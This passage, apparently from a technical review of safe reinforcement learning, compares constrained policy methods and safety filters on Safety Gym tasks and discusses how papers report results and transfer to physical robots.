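With a limit of 25, all three policies pass the average-cost test, and A and C also pass TRC's test. Only A satisfies Canary's constraint, even though C easily meets the 2% target. Whether rejecting C is a mistake depends on whether the designer finds one episode in 200 with a cost of 200 acceptable.

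Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times on three tasks with $\varepsilon = 0.02$. One task was a GPU version of Point Goal with a cost limit of 100 per episode, four times the usual 25. The results below are averages over the second half of training.

| Method | Episodes over the limit | Training runs meeting the 2% target | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| CPO, limiting the share of bad episodes | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
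| CPPO, a Lagrangian method limiting CVaR | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| CVaR-CPO, a trust-region method limiting CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |

Canary and CVaR-CPO are equally reliable here, and all the safer methods get only a small fraction of PPO's return. Canary is more reliable on the other tasks. With an ant on a limited battery, all of Canary's runs met the target, while none of CVaR-CPO's did. On a small grid of icy tiles, 87% of Canary's runs met it, compared with 53% of CVaR-CPO's. But Canary's safety with the ant came with a much lower return, 81 compared with 203 for CPO, which narrowly missed the target with 3.0% of episodes over the limit.

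On Point Goal and the ant task, Canary never converged to a policy that met its own constraint. In a typical Point Goal run, the limit was 5 standard deviations above the mean instead of the required 7. Most runs still met the 2% target because the inequality is very conservative. Under a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding such a limit would be less than one in a million, but the actual rate was about 1%. This casts doubt on TRC's assumption of normality, although an average over the worst eighth of episodes depends less on the extreme tail.

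Tangri and Calliess also extend CPO's worst-case bound to their constraint. The bound goes to infinity as the cost discount factor approaches 1, and they set that factor to exactly 1 in their experiments, so the bound guarantees nothing about those results.

### Blocking unsafe actions during training

TRC and Canary both tolerate some violations, including violations during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unacceptable when a single failure would be catastrophic. It requires a zero probability of ever failing and enforces this with a safety filter, a program that checks every proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones.

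The filter must do more than check whether an action causes an immediate collision. A car that needs 50 centimetres to stop and is 40 centimetres from a wall has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The filter therefore needs the largest set of states from which the robot can stay safe forever, and the actions certain to keep it there. A perfect filter leaves those actions unchanged and replaces all others. Every episode must also start inside the safe set, and the environment's rules must stay the same over time.

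Under these assumptions, their theorem has three parts:

- The robot never leaves the safe set, whatever the learning algorithm proposes.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with the filter, provided that its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.
- A policy within some margin of the best possible return in the filtered environment is within the same margin of the best policy that never fails.

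The third part follows because a perfect filter allows all safe actions and no others, so choosing the best action before filtering is equivalent to choosing the best safe action. The learning algorithm needs no cost signal, but the finished policy must still run with the filter.

So a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance compared with the best policy that never fails, but it can compared with a policy that is allowed some cost. In the earlier example of direct routes and detours, a robot that always takes detours has a return of about 38, compared with 40 under a cost limit of 25 and 54 without a limit. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a filter could also slow learning.

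Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters with the Car robot on simplified versions of Safety-Gymnasium's Goal and Circle tasks. The walls, pillars and goal stayed in place, and only the robot's starting position changed. Both filters used a fallback policy trained to keep the robot safe. One also used a neural network to predict whether the robot could still stay safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated robot slowed almost to a stop without hitting anything.

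The simulating filter had no violations in five training runs on each task. The predicting filter had some because its network made errors, but it had fewer than CPO or unfiltered SAC. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the baselines' returns, and on Circle the agent with the simulating filter had a clearly higher return than unfiltered SAC. CPO had much lower returns after the same 100,000 or 150,000 steps, although it caught up on Goal with longer training. The filtered agents used SAC, which reuses old data, so filtering alone does not explain why they learned faster than CPO.

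The zero counts only violations during the task policy's training. The fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps in the simulator, 20 times as many as were allotted to the Goal task, and it presumably hit obstacles while learning to avoid them. A designer can reuse a filter for new tasks as long as the robot and the dangers it faces stay the same, so these violations need to happen only once. They harm nobody in simulation, but they could if a robot had to learn its filter in the real world.

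### When the safe set is unknown

Critics of this stricter view usually reply that designers rarely know enough to build such a filter. The simulating filter relies on an accurate simulator and on a stationary car being safe among fixed obstacles. In Safety Gym's Button task, a gremlin can run into a stationary robot, so stopping would not be a reliable fallback.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes a filter that learns how the system moves and tracks its own uncertainty. The filter still needs a backup controller and a region where that controller is known to be safe. Across ten control problems, the filtered policies were fully safe at the end of training, but some violations occurred early in training, before the learned model was accurate.

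On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the known safe region was too small, so the filter replaced the learned policy's action with the backup controller's at every step. The backup controller kept the robot safe and collected the full survival reward of 1,000. Goodall leaves finding larger safe regions for complex robots as an open problem.

Filtering unsafe actions is even harder with camera images. On the Goal task, Oh and colleagues calculated the distance to danger from lidar readings, and on Circle from the robot's exact position. A camera image contains neither. Researchers have built filters for visual inputs, but these have to infer the state from the image. The predicting filter's violations show that learned estimates can let unsafe actions through even with lidar.

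CPO needs less prior knowledge than a filter, so the two are not direct substitutes. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) point out in *safe-control-gym* that safe control methods differ in how much they assume about the system. Their benchmark gives algorithms the equations of motion, which Safety Gym does not provide. A fair comparison should therefore state what prior knowledge each method used and include any violations incurred in gaining it.

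### How papers report their results

Most experiments use few training runs. The table groups eleven sets of experiments on Safety Gym or environments derived from it.

| Training runs per task | Experiments |
|---|---|
| 3 | Ray and colleagues; Hogewind and colleagues |
| 5 | As and colleagues (LAMBDA); Huang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; *CSPO*; Kim and Oh; Oh and colleagues |
| 10 | As and colleagues (ActSafe); Tomilin and colleagues |
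| 30 | Tangri and Calliess |

Eight of the eleven papers used five runs or fewer. In the 30-run experiments, 26 of Canary's 30 runs on Point Goal met the target. At that success rate, the chance that every run succeeds is 49% with five runs and 65% with three. A paper with so few runs could easily report a method as always safe when about one training run in eight fails.

Faster simulation leaves much less reason not to repeat training runs. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, rebuilt Safety Gym tasks for GPUs and similar hardware, and they list repeated runs for statistical evaluation among the benefits. But in this kind of training, the policy may change many times within one episode, so the episode's total cost mixes the behaviour of several policies. To address this, they start different copies of the environment at different points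 in the episode, then combine short segments from the current policy to estimate the cost of a whole episode.

Costs during training also get less attention than final scores, although Ray and colleagues introduced the cost rate to measure them. Kim and Oh plot the total number of violations during training for the Point robot. For their other robots, they plot only violations over time, which makes the total hard to work out. Goodall's main results table covers performance at the end of training, and Tangri and Calliess average over the second half of training. Oh and colleagues count violations from the first step of task training but leave out those that occur while the filter is being trained.

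Cost limits also vary. Ray and colleagues used 25, *SB-TRPO* used 0, Huang and colleagues used 2 for images, and Tangri and Calliess used 100 for Point Goal. The limit of 100 applies to single episodes rather than the average, so it is not simply four times as lenient as the limit of 25. Different purposes can justify different limits, but "satisfies the constraint" means something different in each paper, and comparing only the pass rates hides this.

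### Evidence from physical robots

The most direct evidence in these papers comes from Kim and Oh, who trained policies in a simulation of Clearpath's Jackal, a wheeled robot, and ran them on the real robot without further training. The robot had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles and walls. In training, a collision ended the episode and added a cost for every remaining step, so one early collision could lead to a very high total cost. They tested each method, including WCSAC, an off-policy method that also limits CVaR, in ten episodes on the real robot.

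| Method | Total reward | Episodes ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.5 | 0 of 10 |
| CPO | 3.2 | 4 of 10 |
| WCSAC | −0.6 | 0 of 10 |

TRC was the only method that both avoided collisions and earned a high reward. This result fits the argument for limiting the worst episodes, but it is based on only ten episodes per method. If four collisions were distributed at random among the 20 TRC and CPO episodes, all four would occur in CPO's episodes about 4% of the time. A policy that crashes in a quarter of its episodes would still complete ten without a crash about 6% of the time.

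The experiment is also weak evidence about the benchmark itself, because the Jackal policies were never trained on Safety Gym, so only the rankings can be compared. With Point and Car, TRC scored highest, CPO second and WCSAC third, and ranking the methods by reward on the Jackal gives the same order. With Doggo, WCSAC scored higher than CPO. Three methods would fall into a given order by chance one time in six, so this agreement adds little evidence.

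Safety Gym was not designed to test whether a policy transfers from simulation to a real robot. According to Yuan and colleagues, it randomizes the starting state but not physical properties such as the robot's mass. A policy can therefore meet Safety Gym's cost limit without being tested on the differences between the simulation and a real robot. Yuan and colleagues' own benchmark can vary physical properties, sensor noise and outside forces. Later work, including *SPiDR* (2025) and *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), treats safe transfer as a separate problem.

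*PPO-EAL* (2026) trains a policy in simulation with a constrained version of PPO, then tests it on a real gear-assembly task without retraining. Its limits cover quantities that matter on a real machine, such as torque and contact force, but they too apply to average violation rates. The test shows that constrained learning can be tried on hardware, but not that a good Safety Gym score predicts success there, because the policy was trained in a different simulator, Isaac Lab. Testing that prediction would require training several algorithms on Safety Gym's tasks, building the same tasks for a physical robot, and checking whether the safest policies in simulation are also the safest on the robot.
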